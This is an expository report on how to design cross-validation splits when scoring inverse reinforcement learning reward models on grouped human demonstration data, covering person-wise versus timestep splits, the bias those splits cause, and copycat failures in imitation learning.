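# Cross-validation designs for sequential human demonstration data

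## What is split when a reward model is tested on human demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. A researcher records behavior, such as a driver's choice of roads, and searches for a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, under which those choices make sense. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) credits Ng and Russell with first proposing the problem. One reason to work on it is to build computational models of human and animal behavior. IRL also appeals to engineers because it could learn a formula for driving well from people's driving. Most people can drive, but few could write down that formula, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

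Researchers can't observe a driver's true reward, so they usually judge an inferred reward by how well it predicts behavior. In cross-validation, they set aside part of the recorded behavior, fit the reward to the rest, and test its predictions on the part they set aside. With human recordings, "part of the behavior" is ambiguous because the data are grouped, with many decisions in one trip, many trips by one person, and many people on the same roads. Researchers can set aside scattered decisions or whole people, and the resulting scores measure different things.

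### States, actions, dynamics and reward

IRL takes its terms from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of someone making one choice after another. A state is the information about the surroundings that matters for the next decision. For a driver, this might be the current junction, the destination and the traffic. An action is one of the options available in that state, such as turning left. The dynamics give the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is a number for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

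Ordinary reinforcement learning computes a good policy from a known reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from observed states and actions. In practice, this often means estimating a short list of weights on features the researcher has chosen. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) weights a driver's speed, acceleration, jerk, closeness to other cars, and the braking that the driver forces on others. Even so, infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behavior, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes.

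### The noisy-choice model

People make slips, and they vary. If a model assumed that drivers always take the best road, a single odd turn would have probability zero and would rule out an otherwise good reward. Most IRL work on people avoids this with a softer rule, in which better actions are more likely and no action is impossible:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}$$

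Here Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s plus the reward it leads to later. Suppose the three roads at a junction have Q values of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the driver takes the best road with probability 0.67, the second with 0.24 and the worst with 0.09. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) multiplies Q by a constant η, which represents how reliably a person picks the better option and is 1 by default. At η = 2, the probability of taking the best road would rise to 0.87.

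The rule is called a softmax or a Boltzmann distribution. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists several IRL methods that use it, along with studies in which it predicted human actions well. The rule is also called "maximum entropy", a name that comes from a different way of deriving the same exponential form. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) follows the principle that, among all distributions consistent with the data, one should choose the one with the highest entropy because it is the least committed.

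How Q follows from the reward is a separate assumption, and papers differ on it. In the version that Gleave and Toyer derive,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a),$$

where the expectation runs over the possible next states s′. A computer works backward from the end of the task, filling in V and then Q, and the log probability of an action comes out as Q(s, a) − V(s). This gives the imagined driver full foresight to the end of the trip. Zhang and colleagues doubt that people do anything so laborious while walking across a room, and use a shortcut: the value of heading for an object is its reward times a discount raised to the distance.

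*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the depth of look-ahead varies from state to state. It compares this model with adversarial IRL (AIRL), a common method that trains a reward and a policy against each other and assumes full foresight. The two methods' rewards correlated at about 0.75 on a road-crossing task, but their predictions differed greatly, as the scores below show. A prediction score therefore always evaluates a reward together with a model of how people plan, and a poor score may be due to either.

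Some authors apply the exponential rule to whole trajectories instead of single actions. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a driver considers a set of candidate maneuvers, each five seconds long, and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Gleave and Toyer prove that choosing step by step also gives every feasible trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward when the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. The units of the score still differ, so a log-likelihood over some thirty candidate maneuvers is not comparable with one over three turns at a junction.

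### From one trip to a score

Take a trajectory that starts in state s₀ and runs through T decisions. Its probability is a product: the probability of the start, then for each timestep the probability of the action and the probability of the state that followed. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \log I(s_0) \;+\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

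Here θ denotes the reward parameters, I the distribution of starting states, and P the dynamics. If the researcher knows the dynamics, only the first sum depends on θ. The other terms are the same for every reward, so both fitting and scoring can ignore them. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) accordingly defines the IRL problem as maximizing the sum of log action probabilities, discounted so that later decisions count less.

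The dynamics still matter, but only through Q, which depends on where each action leads. The simplification fails when the researcher has to learn the dynamics from the same demonstrations, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016).

The sum also assumes that action probabilities can be multiplied, which is legitimate if, as Zhang and colleagues put it, the states are Markovian and the action decisions are independent. This means that once the model has the current state, nothing earlier in the trip should help to predict the next action, but recorded states seldom contain everything that influences a person's choices.

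Long trips have lower likelihoods than short ones simply because their likelihoods multiply more probabilities. Dividing the sum of log action probabilities by the number of decisions removes this effect. If those decisions were not used to fit the model, the result is the held-out log-likelihood in nats per decision, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. The score is zero if the model gave every action taken a probability of 1, and negative otherwise. Some papers flip the sign and report a loss, where lower is better. Exponentiating the score gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the actions taken, as *mini-psych-agent* (2026) shows for a similar per-decision score.

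A score needs a baseline, usually a chance model that spreads its probability evenly over the available actions. With three roads at each junction, chance scores −ln 3, or −1.10. Suppose the driver from the example meets three junctions, each with roads whose Q values are 2, 1 and 0, and takes the best road twice and the worst road once. The log probabilities are −0.41, −0.41 and −2.41, which average −1.07. The model's top choice was right two times out of three, but its score barely beats chance because one confident mistake lowers the total about as much as six correct predictions.

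Published scores show the same thing on a larger scale. In the crossing task of Kim and colleagues, participants had five actions, so giving each action equal probability would lose 1.61 nats per decision. Standard AIRL ranked the participant's actual choice first in 55% of held-out decisions but still lost 15.67 nats per decision on average. Its misses must therefore have lost more than 30 nats each on average, which corresponds to a probability below one in a trillion for an action the participant actually took. The variable-foresight model ranked the right action first 65% of the time and lost 1.58 nats, slightly better than equal probabilities. The two models would seem fairly close if only their accuracies were reported.

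Differences between useful models tend to be smaller. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, fitted rewards to the routes of cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. A ship can stay put or move to one of six neighboring cells on a hexagonal grid, except where land blocks the way, and choosing at random scores −1.90 nats per decision. A reward that adds up weighted features scored −1.76, and a more flexible neural-network reward scored −1.49. These scores correspond to probabilities of 15%, 17% and 23% for the typical action. Averaging per decision gives more weight to ships with many recorded decisions, so they also averaged by vessel. The gain in likelihood from the flexible reward was then 51% instead of 30%.

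### Why hold data out, and how K-fold cross-validation does it

In a simulation, researchers can use a better test than prediction: they pick a reward, generate behavior from it, run IRL and compare the recovered reward with the one they picked. Zhang and colleagues started with this test in an artificial grid world, where their algorithm recovered the rewards accurately once it had enough data. They then studied 25 people walking through a virtual room with a path to follow, targets to collect and obstacles to avoid. These people's true rewards were unknown, so the researchers had to test the algorithm by prediction instead.

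Scoring the prediction on the same decisions used to fit the reward would overstate its accuracy. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that make those decisions most probable, including their accidental features, so a flexible enough reward can keep improving its training score long after the fit has stopped capturing anything general.

K-fold cross-validation gives a fairer score without permanently setting aside any data. The researcher divides the data into K parts, called folds, fits the reward on all but one, and scores the remaining fold. This is repeated until each fold has been left out once, so every decision gets exactly one score, from a model that did not train on it. The result is the average of these scores. When K equals the number of units, each fold is a single unit and the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Zhang and colleagues used this version.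 Each person crossed the room four times under each of four instructions, and the researchers estimated the person's rewards from three crossings and tested them on the fourth, leaving out each crossing in turn, for a total of 400 fits. They scored the fits by the angle between predicted and actual headings and by how many objects a simulated walker hit, rather than by likelihood, but the folds work the same way with any score.

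K-fold cross-validation produces K slightly different rewards, so the average score describes the fitting procedure at that amount of data more than any one reward that researchers go on to interpret. Many IRL studies do not rotate the test set, since a single fit can take a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues, for example, fixed one test set in advance, with 8 of the 40 layouts in the crossing task and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios in a highway task.

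Nothing in this recipe settles what goes into a fold. The folds could contain single decisions, drawn at random, or they could contain people.

### The levels of the data, and a running example

Most of the levels are nested. Each timestep belongs to one trajectory, each trajectory to one session, and each session to one demonstrator. Not every dataset has all of these levels. The Arctic data, for example, contain 3,186 voyages by 202 vessels but nothing that corresponds to a recording session. Papers also use the terms differently. Huang and colleagues cut each car's 50-to-70-second pass along a stretch of highway into five-second pieces and call each piece a trajectory. In this report, the whole pass is the trajectory.

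Environments are not nested within participants. All 52 participants in Kim and colleagues' crossing task shared the same 40 layouts, and the 47 highway drivers shared 22 traffic scenarios. Holding out a layout therefore removes part of every participant's data.

An imaginary dataset will make the comparisons concrete. Twenty-four people each take part in 3 sessions of 10 trips, and each trip involves about 50 decisions about which road to take at a junction. There are 6 maps, and every person drives each map 5 times. This gives 72 sessions, 720 trips and about 36,000 decisions. Similar real datasets exist. For example, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues trained a route model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*.

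With six folds, all five splits hold out about 6,000 decisions at a time and leave the other 30,000 for training. The splits differ only in which decisions are held out together.

| Split unit | One fold holds out | Training data still include |
|---|---|---|
| Timestep | 6,000 scattered decisions | other decisions from the same trips |
| Trajectory | 120 whole trips | other trips from the same sessions |
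| Session | 12 whole sessions | other sessions by the same people |
| Demonstrator | 4 people, with all their trips | other people on the same 6 maps |
| Environment | 1 map, with everyone's trips on it | the same 24 people on the other 5 maps |

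## When does a held-out score estimate the right kind of generalization?

Splitting the driving data by timestep and splitting it by demonstrator can give very different scores for the same reward model. To choose between the scores, a researcher has to decide on the prediction target, which is the future case the score should represent. The makers of a navigation app may want to predict an existing customer's next trip, while a traffic planner may care about drivers outside the study.

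### The condition for an unbiased score

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, prove that cross-validation is unbiased if each held-out fold relates to its training data in the same way as the future case relates to the final model's training data. Unbiased means that if researchers collected many datasets in the same way and scored each one, the mean score would equal the true expected performance, although any single score could differ from it.

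The proof is short. Let D be the training data and θ̂(D) the reward parameters that the researcher fits to them. The score for one decision is the log probability of action a in state s under those parameters, so it depends only on s, a and D. Now suppose that a held-out decision and its training data have the same joint distribution as a future decision and its training data. Any formula that takes s, a and D as inputs then has the same expected value in both cases, and the log probability is such a formula. The cross-validation score is an average of log probabilities, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the terms depend on one another. Therefore

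$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_{\hat\theta(D_{-i})}(a_i\mid s_i)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\hat\theta(D)}(a_*\mid s_*)\right]$$

where D₋ᵢ is the data outside the fold that contains decision i, and (s\*, a\*) is the future decision.

Rabinowicz and Rosset wrote their proof for squared error, but the same argument works for any loss function, including negative log-likelihood. Yuval and Rosset (2025) write out the general version in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*.

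The condition does not require independence. Correlation between training and test data does no harm if the future case will have the same correlation with the training data. Rabinowicz and Rosset say many researchers are mistaken in believing that correlated data always make cross-validation too optimistic. They disagree with Roberts and colleagues, whose 2017 guidance for ecologists favors blocked folds that keep correlated observations apart.

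A random split by timestep can be the right choice if a phone's GPS drops out at random moments and a researcher wants to fill in the missing turns. Each missing turn has recorded turns from the same trip before and after it, just as a randomly held-out timestep does. This split is unsuitable for predicting a new driver's trip, because the training data include other choices by the driver being tested.

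The condition also requires future states to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. That may be false for next year's trips or trips on a seventh map, and Rabinowicz and Rosset leave such cases to further research. The condition also assumes that the models being scored are trained on as much data as the final model, which is only approximately true in cross-validation. With six folds split by demonstrator, each fit uses 20 of the 24 drivers, so the score will usually be a little worse than a model fitted to all 24 would get. Researchers tend to ignore this difference, which is reasonable with many people and less so with few.

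### A population with two types of driver

Suppose drivers come in two equally common types and repeatedly choose between a safe route and a fast one. Cautious drivers take the safe route with probability 0.881, and hurried drivers with probability 0.119. Under the softmax rule, the safe route's Q value is 2 higher than the fast route's for a cautious driver and 2 lower for a hurried one. A researcher has recorded enough choices by each driver for a model with one weight per driver to recover these differences almost exactly.

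On held-out choices by the same people, this model scores 0.881 × ln 0.881 + 0.119 × ln 0.119, or −0.365 nats per decision. The researcher doesn't know a new person's type, so the best forecast is 50–50, which scores ln 0.5, or −0.693. Each score is correct for its own prediction target, and the difference of 0.328 nats is the value of knowing which type of person is driving. Since there are only two routes, −0.693 is also the chance score, so a model that predicts familiar drivers well does no better than chance on a new one.

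A model with one weight per person has no weight for someone outside the training data, so anyone who holds out whole people must also choose a rule for forecasting their behavior. One option is the 50–50 forecast. Another is to use the weight of a randomly chosen driver from the training data. That driver has the right type half the time, which gives a score of −0.365, and the wrong type otherwise, which gives −1.889. The average is −1.127, much worse than chance.

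Fitting a single weight to all drivers doesn't fully remove the problem. Suppose three of the study's only four drivers happen to be cautious. The pooled model predicts the safe route with probability 0.69. It scores −0.619 on held-out choices from these drivers, which seems better than chance, but −0.771 on new drivers from the evenly mixed population. The model doesn't use driver identity, but its weight and the held-out choices both reflect the accidental makeup of the sample. Rabinowicz and Rosset make the same point about regression, where even a method that estimates only population-wide coefficients gets a biased score when the target is a new group.

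### The covariance behind the bias

The size of the bias follows from the formula for the log-likelihood. Let y be 1 if the driver takes the safe route and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability of the safe route. The log-likelihood of one choice is

$$\log(1-p) + y\,\ell, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where ℓ is the predicted log odds. The expected value of the product yℓ is the product of the two expected values plus their covariance. If the researcher applies the same prediction rule to held-out choices and to new people, then the predictions have the same distribution in both cases, and so do the choices. Everything cancels except the covariance:

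$$\text{held-out score} - \text{true score} = \operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i, y_i) - \operatorname{Cov}(\ell_*, y_*)$$

The subscript i marks a held-out choice and the asterisk a future one. The covariances compare choices made in the same circumstances, since a model should get credit for predicting that most people avoid a flooded road. If a new person's choices have nothing else in common with the training data, the last term is zero and the held-out score is too good by the first term. Yuval and Rosset derive this result for a broad family of losses. For three roads at a junction, the same steps give a sum of three covariances, each between a road's log probability and whether the driver took that road.

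In the two-type example, ℓ is 2 for cautious drivers and −2 for hurried ones, and its covariance with the choice is 0.762. Subtracting this from −0.365 gives −1.127, the score for borrowing a known driver's weight. The formula holds the prediction rule fixed, so a corrected score estimates how well that rule would do with new people. A different rule may do better. In this example, giving both choices equal probability would score −0.693.

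For squared error and linear models, Rabinowicz and Rosset give an explicit correction. When the target is a new group that shares nothing with the training groups, the corrected error is

$$CV_c = CV + \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{tr}\left(H_{cv}\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{y})\right)$$

Each row of the matrix H_cv contains one held-out prediction's weights on the training outcomes, with zeros for the outcomes in its own fold. Cov(y, y) contains the covariances between outcomes, and tr sums the diagonal of the product. If outcomes in different folds are uncorrelated, the correction is zero.

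### How well the correction works

Rabinowicz and Rosset tested the formula on simulated data with eight groups of 50 observations. The true squared error for a new group was 60.0. The corrected estimate averaged 60.1, whether they supplied the true variances or estimated them from the data. Plain cross-validation underestimated the error. The corrected estimate had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 across simulated datasets, so an unbiased score from a single study can easily be off by a fifth.

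The bias can change which model a researcher picks. In purchase records from a Black Friday sale, Rabinowicz and Rosset fitted three models to 100 customers at a time and tested them on 900 others. The model that used only product category predicted best for new customers. It also had the best corrected score, but a model that added predictors such as age, gender and occupation had the best score under plain cross-validation. This is likely because these traits are the same for all of a customer's purchases, so a model can use them to identify individual customers. The bias doesn't always favor the larger model. In California housing data, plain cross-validation overstated the largest model's performance least.

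Yuval and Rosset use simulation to correct log-likelihood scores. They estimate how much people differ, simulate people with newly drawn traits, and generate those people's choices in the recorded situations. They refit the model to each simulated dataset and measure how the predicted log odds of a held-out choice vary with the choice itself. In one test, they compared logistic models with 2, 7 and 10 predictors on samples of 110 observations. Plain cross-validation reversed the correct ranking of the three models for new groups, while the corrected score ranked them correctly. The correction also removed most of the bias in the score of a smile-detecting neural network trained on photographs of 100 celebrities and tested on 900 others. It worked less well for the log-likelihood of Airbnb listings in new neighborhoods, where a few very large errors dominated.

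A researcher could apply the same idea to IRL, but it would take hundreds of refits, each of which may require solving the driver's planning problem again, and the result would depend on a correct model of how people differ. Holding out whole people takes only a handful of fits and doesn't require such a model. If some people contribute far more data than others, averaging scores by person, as Vaidheeswaran and colleagues did by vessel, gives a score for a randomly chosen new person.

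### The same recordings under two splits

In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) used recordings of human movement to measure the effect of the split. Thirty people had carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. The dataset had 10,299 records, each summarizing 2.56 seconds of motion with 561 numbers. The researchers trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to recognize the six activities.

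Splitting the records at random gave an error rate of about 2%, which barely changed with the number of people or folds. Holding out whole people gave an error rate of 27% with two people and two folds. This fell to 9% with 30 people, and to about 7% with 30 folds as well. Much of the 27% came from a lack of training data, since a forest trained on one person has examples of only one way of walking. The fairest comparison is therefore at 30 people and 30 folds, where the error rate is about 2% with random splits and about 7% when whole people are held out.

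Saeb and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with medical diagnosis, illustrate the danger of splitting recordings at random with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, so a classifier tested on new people gets about half of them right. But if there are ten recordings of each person and the researcher splits them at random, the classifier can score 100% by memorizing which speed belongs to which person, for example that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill.

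Their simulation varied how recognizable people were. Each number in a simulated record was the sum of four parts. The first depended on disease status and was 0.5 for patients and -0.5 for healthy people. The other three were drawn from normal distributions: a personal part that stayed the same in all of one person's records, a part that changed from record to record, and a small part that everyone shared. The researchers varied the standard deviations of the personal part (b) and the changing part (c) from 0 to 2. They simulated 4 to 32 people with 100 records each, and generated ten more people to measure each classifier's true error.

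With few people, raising b alone barely changed the error under a random split, because the classifier had seen nearly everyone in training. The error under a split by person rose sharply. The true error stayed close to the error under the split by person, so the random split greatly underestimated it. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew and individuals became harder to tell apart.

Saeb and colleagues then reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical prediction. Twenty-eight of them split individual records at random. Among the papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for random splits and 13% for splits by person. These papers studied different conditions with different sensors, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than the simulation.

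### The objections to holding out people

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the views of two of the Saeb paper's reviewers, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, with a reply from Saeb and colleagues. Little argued that holding out people can itself produce a wrong estimate. He imagined generating each record by picking a person at random and then drawing at random from that person's own distribution. The records cluster by person, but each is an independent draw from the same overall mixture, so a random split is valid. Holding out a person removes one part of the mixture from training and then tests the model on only that part.

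He supported this with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For the feature he plotted, each person's values differed significantly in distribution from everyone else's. But successive recordings of the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06, which he took as a sign that the recordings were effectively independent.

Little's mathematics is right if future records come from the same mixture, that is, from people already in the study. A doctor who diagnoses new patients needs an estimate for people outside the study, even if the correlation within each person is low. In the two-type example, each driver's choices are independent, so successive choices have zero correlation within a driver. But across the population, two choices by the same driver have a correlation of 0.58, because one choice is a strong clue to the driver's type. That correlation makes a random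 split too optimistic for new people. If the study recruited people at random from the target population, the mismatch between a held-out person and the rest is harmless, because a new person will differ from the participants in the same way, on average, and the score should reflect that difference.

Little's other objections are stronger. He warned that holding out a person may remove a pattern that no one else in the data shows, so the model underfits. This is a real problem in small studies, since the final model will train on everyone. He also noted that people vary so much that scores differ widely from one held-out person to the next. And a split by person can't remove a confound that runs across people. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier may learn to detect age and still score well on held-out people. Little suggested running both splits and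 treating an unexpected gap between their scores as a sign of a confound to find and fix.

Varoquaux took a position between the two. He agreed that changing the split can measure a confound's influence but can't correct it. Still, he thought the intended use should determine the split in practical applications. If a model will diagnose new patients, the researcher wants the expected error averaged over people, so all of a person's records should go in either training or test. If it will forecast a known patient's future, the researcher wants the expected error given that patient's past, so the patient's earlier records should go in training and the later ones in test. He also advised against testing on one person at a time and recommended repeated splits that each hold out 10% to 20% of the data. Holding out 4 of the 24 imaginary drivers is within that range.

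In their reply, Saeb and colleagues still advised splitting by person for diagnosis. They argued that with a random split and a small group, an algorithm could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They added that a random split is also wrong for forecasting, because it trains on a patient's later records to predict earlier ones. They conceded that even a split by person can give overly optimistic results when developers keep adjusting a model in response to its test results.

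### What survives of the dispute

Later studies support Saeb and colleagues' main point. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, shuffled the diagnoses among people but gave all of a person's records the same new label. A classifier cannot learn to detect the disease from such data, but it can still learn to recognize each person. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing. When voice recordings from 22 people were split at random, the shuffled labels gave a typical AUC of 0.95. The real labels did no better, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. With data from people tapping on a phone, the real labels did better than the shuffled ones, so a score from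 a random split can reflect both signs of the disease and recognition of individuals.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* reports a more direct check, in which classifiers trained on randomly split movement records identified the individual child every time.

Little's concern about underfitting is also partly right. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of it in models trained on some people and tested on others, but underfitting alone could not explain the gap between the two splits, and recruiting more people reduces underfitting. There is also support for Little's doubt that splitting by person is enough. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies that split by person but counted every time window as independent evidence, and 70–80% of them found an effect that did not exist.

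The diagnostic results probably exaggerate the danger for reward models. A patient has one diagnosis, so recognizing the patient is enough to predict it, whereas a driver takes different roads on different trips, so recognizing the driver helps only to the extent that their habits differ from other people's. The smartphone data are closer to the driving case, since everyone performed all six activities, but the error at 30 people was still more than three times as high for new people as for familiar ones.

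## How do neighbouring timesteps inflate held-out likelihood?

A model can predict a familiar driver well by learning that driver's habits, and a familiar trip well because people often keep doing what they were doing a few seconds earlier. Splitting the driving data at random by timestep leaves almost every held-out decision right next to a training decision. Whether this inflates the score depends on why neighbouring decisions are alike.

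### When a timestep split is fair

Suppose a driver passes 20 highway exits without leaving. The 20 actions may be identical simply because staying on was the best way to the destination at every exit. If the model includes the destination and has the right reward, it already predicts all 20 choices, and only noise remains. If that noise is independent from exit to exit, a neighboring decision in the training data helps no more than any other decision in a similar state. The timestep split then meets the condition for an unbiased score, provided the goal is to predict further decisions by the same people in the same places.

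Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a split like this to choose how far ahead an IRL algorithm should look. They simulated an expert in four small grid-based tasks, put 80% of its state–action pairs in training and 20% in validation, and fitted a reward under each of 20 discount factors. They kept the discount factor whose policy disagreed with the expert in the fewest validation states. Their expert always takes the same action in the same state, so habits or moods can't link its decisions. With this design, repeat visits to a state can still put the same state and action in both sets.

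Lopez-Guzman, Konova and colleagues (2018), in *Risk preferences impose a hidden distortion on measures of choice impulsivity*, scored four models of impatience by leave-one-out cross-validation, holding out one answer at a time. In each session, a participant answered 102 questions, such as whether to take $5 today or $66 in 89 days. Earlier answers didn't change later questions, so the answers didn't form a trajectory that a model could interpolate. A participant's mood could still drift during the session, but a model with two fitted parameters can hardly fit that drift.

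### How a model can use neighboring decisions

On real trips, a driver who is late keeps choosing the fast road, and one who is looking for a gas station keeps heading toward the main street. If the recorded state leaves out these reasons, neighboring choices stay correlated even after the model accounts for the state. This correlation inflates the held-out likelihood only if nearby training decisions can change the fitted model's prediction for the held-out decision.

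Overlapping windows inflate held-out likelihood most directly. If a model's input is a window of ten consecutive decisions and a new window starts at every timestep, adjacent windows share nine decisions, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and held-out sets. A time index has a similar effect. Given the trip number and the time, a flexible model can learn that the driver was in a hurry around minute 12 of trip 84 and use that to predict a held-out decision. Removing the time may not help, because position and speed change slowly enough to serve as substitutes.

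Preprocessing can also leak the answer. If a researcher smooths the car's speed over two seconds on either side of each decision, the smoothed speed at that moment already reflects the braking that the model is supposed to predict. Inferring a hidden destination from the whole trip leaks information in the same way, because the trip includes the decisions around the held-out one. The next recorded state can reveal the action outright, since a car that appears on a side street must have turned onto it.

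Neighbouring timesteps do little to inflate the held-out likelihood of an ordinary IRL model with a few weights shared by all 24 drivers. The weights are fitted to 30,000 training decisions, so the two beside a test decision barely affect them. Inflation is a greater risk for neural-network rewards, models with separate weights for each trip, and any model that takes the recent past as input.

### A driver who repeats the last action

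Suppose, as an extreme case, that a driver choosing between left and right repeats the previous action with probability 0.9. Both actions are equally common overall, and no reward is involved. A predictor that has learned this habit can score very differently depending on which neighboring actions it has as input.

| Actions available to the predictor | Held-out log-likelihood (nats per decision) |
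|---|---|
| The one before and the one after | −0.179 |
| Only the one before | −0.325 |
| Neither | −0.693 |

With only the previous action, the score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325. When both neighboring actions are known, they agree 82% of the time, and the action between them matches them with probability 0.81/0.82, or 0.988. In the other 18% of cases, one neighboring action is left and the other is right, so the best forecast is 50–50. The average score with both neighbors is −0.179.

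In a random 80/20 split by timestep, the chance that both neighbors of a test decision are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. So 96% of test decisions in the interior of a trip have at least one neighbor in training, and 64% have both. A predictor that uses only these immediate neighbors averages a log-likelihood of −0.246 nats per decision. On a new trip with no recorded actions, it would score −0.693. The difference of 0.447 nats comes entirely from filling in gaps between recorded actions, and it is larger than the 0.27 nats by which the neural-network reward beat the simpler one on the Arctic ships.

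Holding out whole trips stops the gap-filling, because the neighbors of every test decision are also in the test set, but it doesn't stop the model from copying the last action. If the model's inputs include the last action, or a velocity that reveals it, the model will score −0.325 on every new trip. That score is correct for predicting the next action of a driver whose last action is known, but it is unrelated to what the driver wants.

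An IRL algorithm can mistake the habit for a preference. Under the softmax rule, a reward of 2.2 for repeating the last action makes repetition nine times as likely as switching, which matches the driver's habit. Both actions lead to equally good futures here, so the difference in Q is just the reward. An algorithm with the last action in its state would therefore infer a preference for repetition, and no test on held-out trips would expose the mistake. Real reward models often include terms that could absorb a habit. For example, the highway model of Huang and colleagues has a weight on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A large weight could mean that drivers value a smooth ride, or only that they are slow to adjust the pedals.

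### Imitators that copy past actions

Copying first became well known in imitation learning, where a network learns to map observations to actions without inferring a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network brakes. The hazard ahead causes both the braking and the light, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats it as a hidden variable.

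de Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the inputs of networks that were learning control tasks and video games. Networks with and without the extra input all reached nearly zero error on held-out decisions by the expert. In the game Pong, the network with the previous action had the lower held-out loss but did worse when it played. They also quoted results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game. Giving a network the car's past positions improved its validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834. The car then drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

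Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In their example, a driver brakes at a red light and switches to the throttle when it turns green. A network that always repeats the driver's previous action gets every timestep right except the switch, but if it drove the car, it would never leave the light. Wen and colleagues proposed that copying arises when successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can easily recover past actions from its inputs.

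To look for copying, they trained networks on six simulated robot-control tasks, giving them the last two observations as input. They then measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. In all six tasks, the networks' actions were more predictable than the expert's, and the networks whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn the least reward. Some of the simulated cheetahs never started to move.

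*Workspace Models* (2026) still lists copying among the risks of giving robots a memory, and newer experiments show that a score on whole held-out demonstrations may reveal little about how well a robot will perform. In one task in *BPP* by Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password, so it needed to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers also trained the network to predict that number. Its predictions became more accurate on unseen expert trajectories, but on trajectories that the robot itself produced, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%. The robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that expert demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot will encounter, so the network can learn many misleading shortcuts besides copying.

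Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared error on 25 held-out demonstrations with results from 930 trials of a real robot arm picking up a ball. With the largest training set, the models with lower held-out error generally did worse on the arm. This is partly because Cowling measured error over 24 future steps for some models and 50 or 100 for others, and errors grow further into the future. But two models measured over the same 50 steps had almost equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials. Almost all of that difference came from trials in which the arm never left its rest position.

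Held-out demonstrations can't expose this failure, because the person in them always moves. For one type of model, cutting the idle seconds from the start of the training demonstrations raised the success rate from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70. Cowling compares the motionless arm to the copying problem but doesn't show that copying kept the arm still.

### Checking for copying in recorded behavior

A roboticist can check for copying by running the robot and seeing whether it moves, but a researcher who infers rewards from people's trips usually has only the recordings to check.

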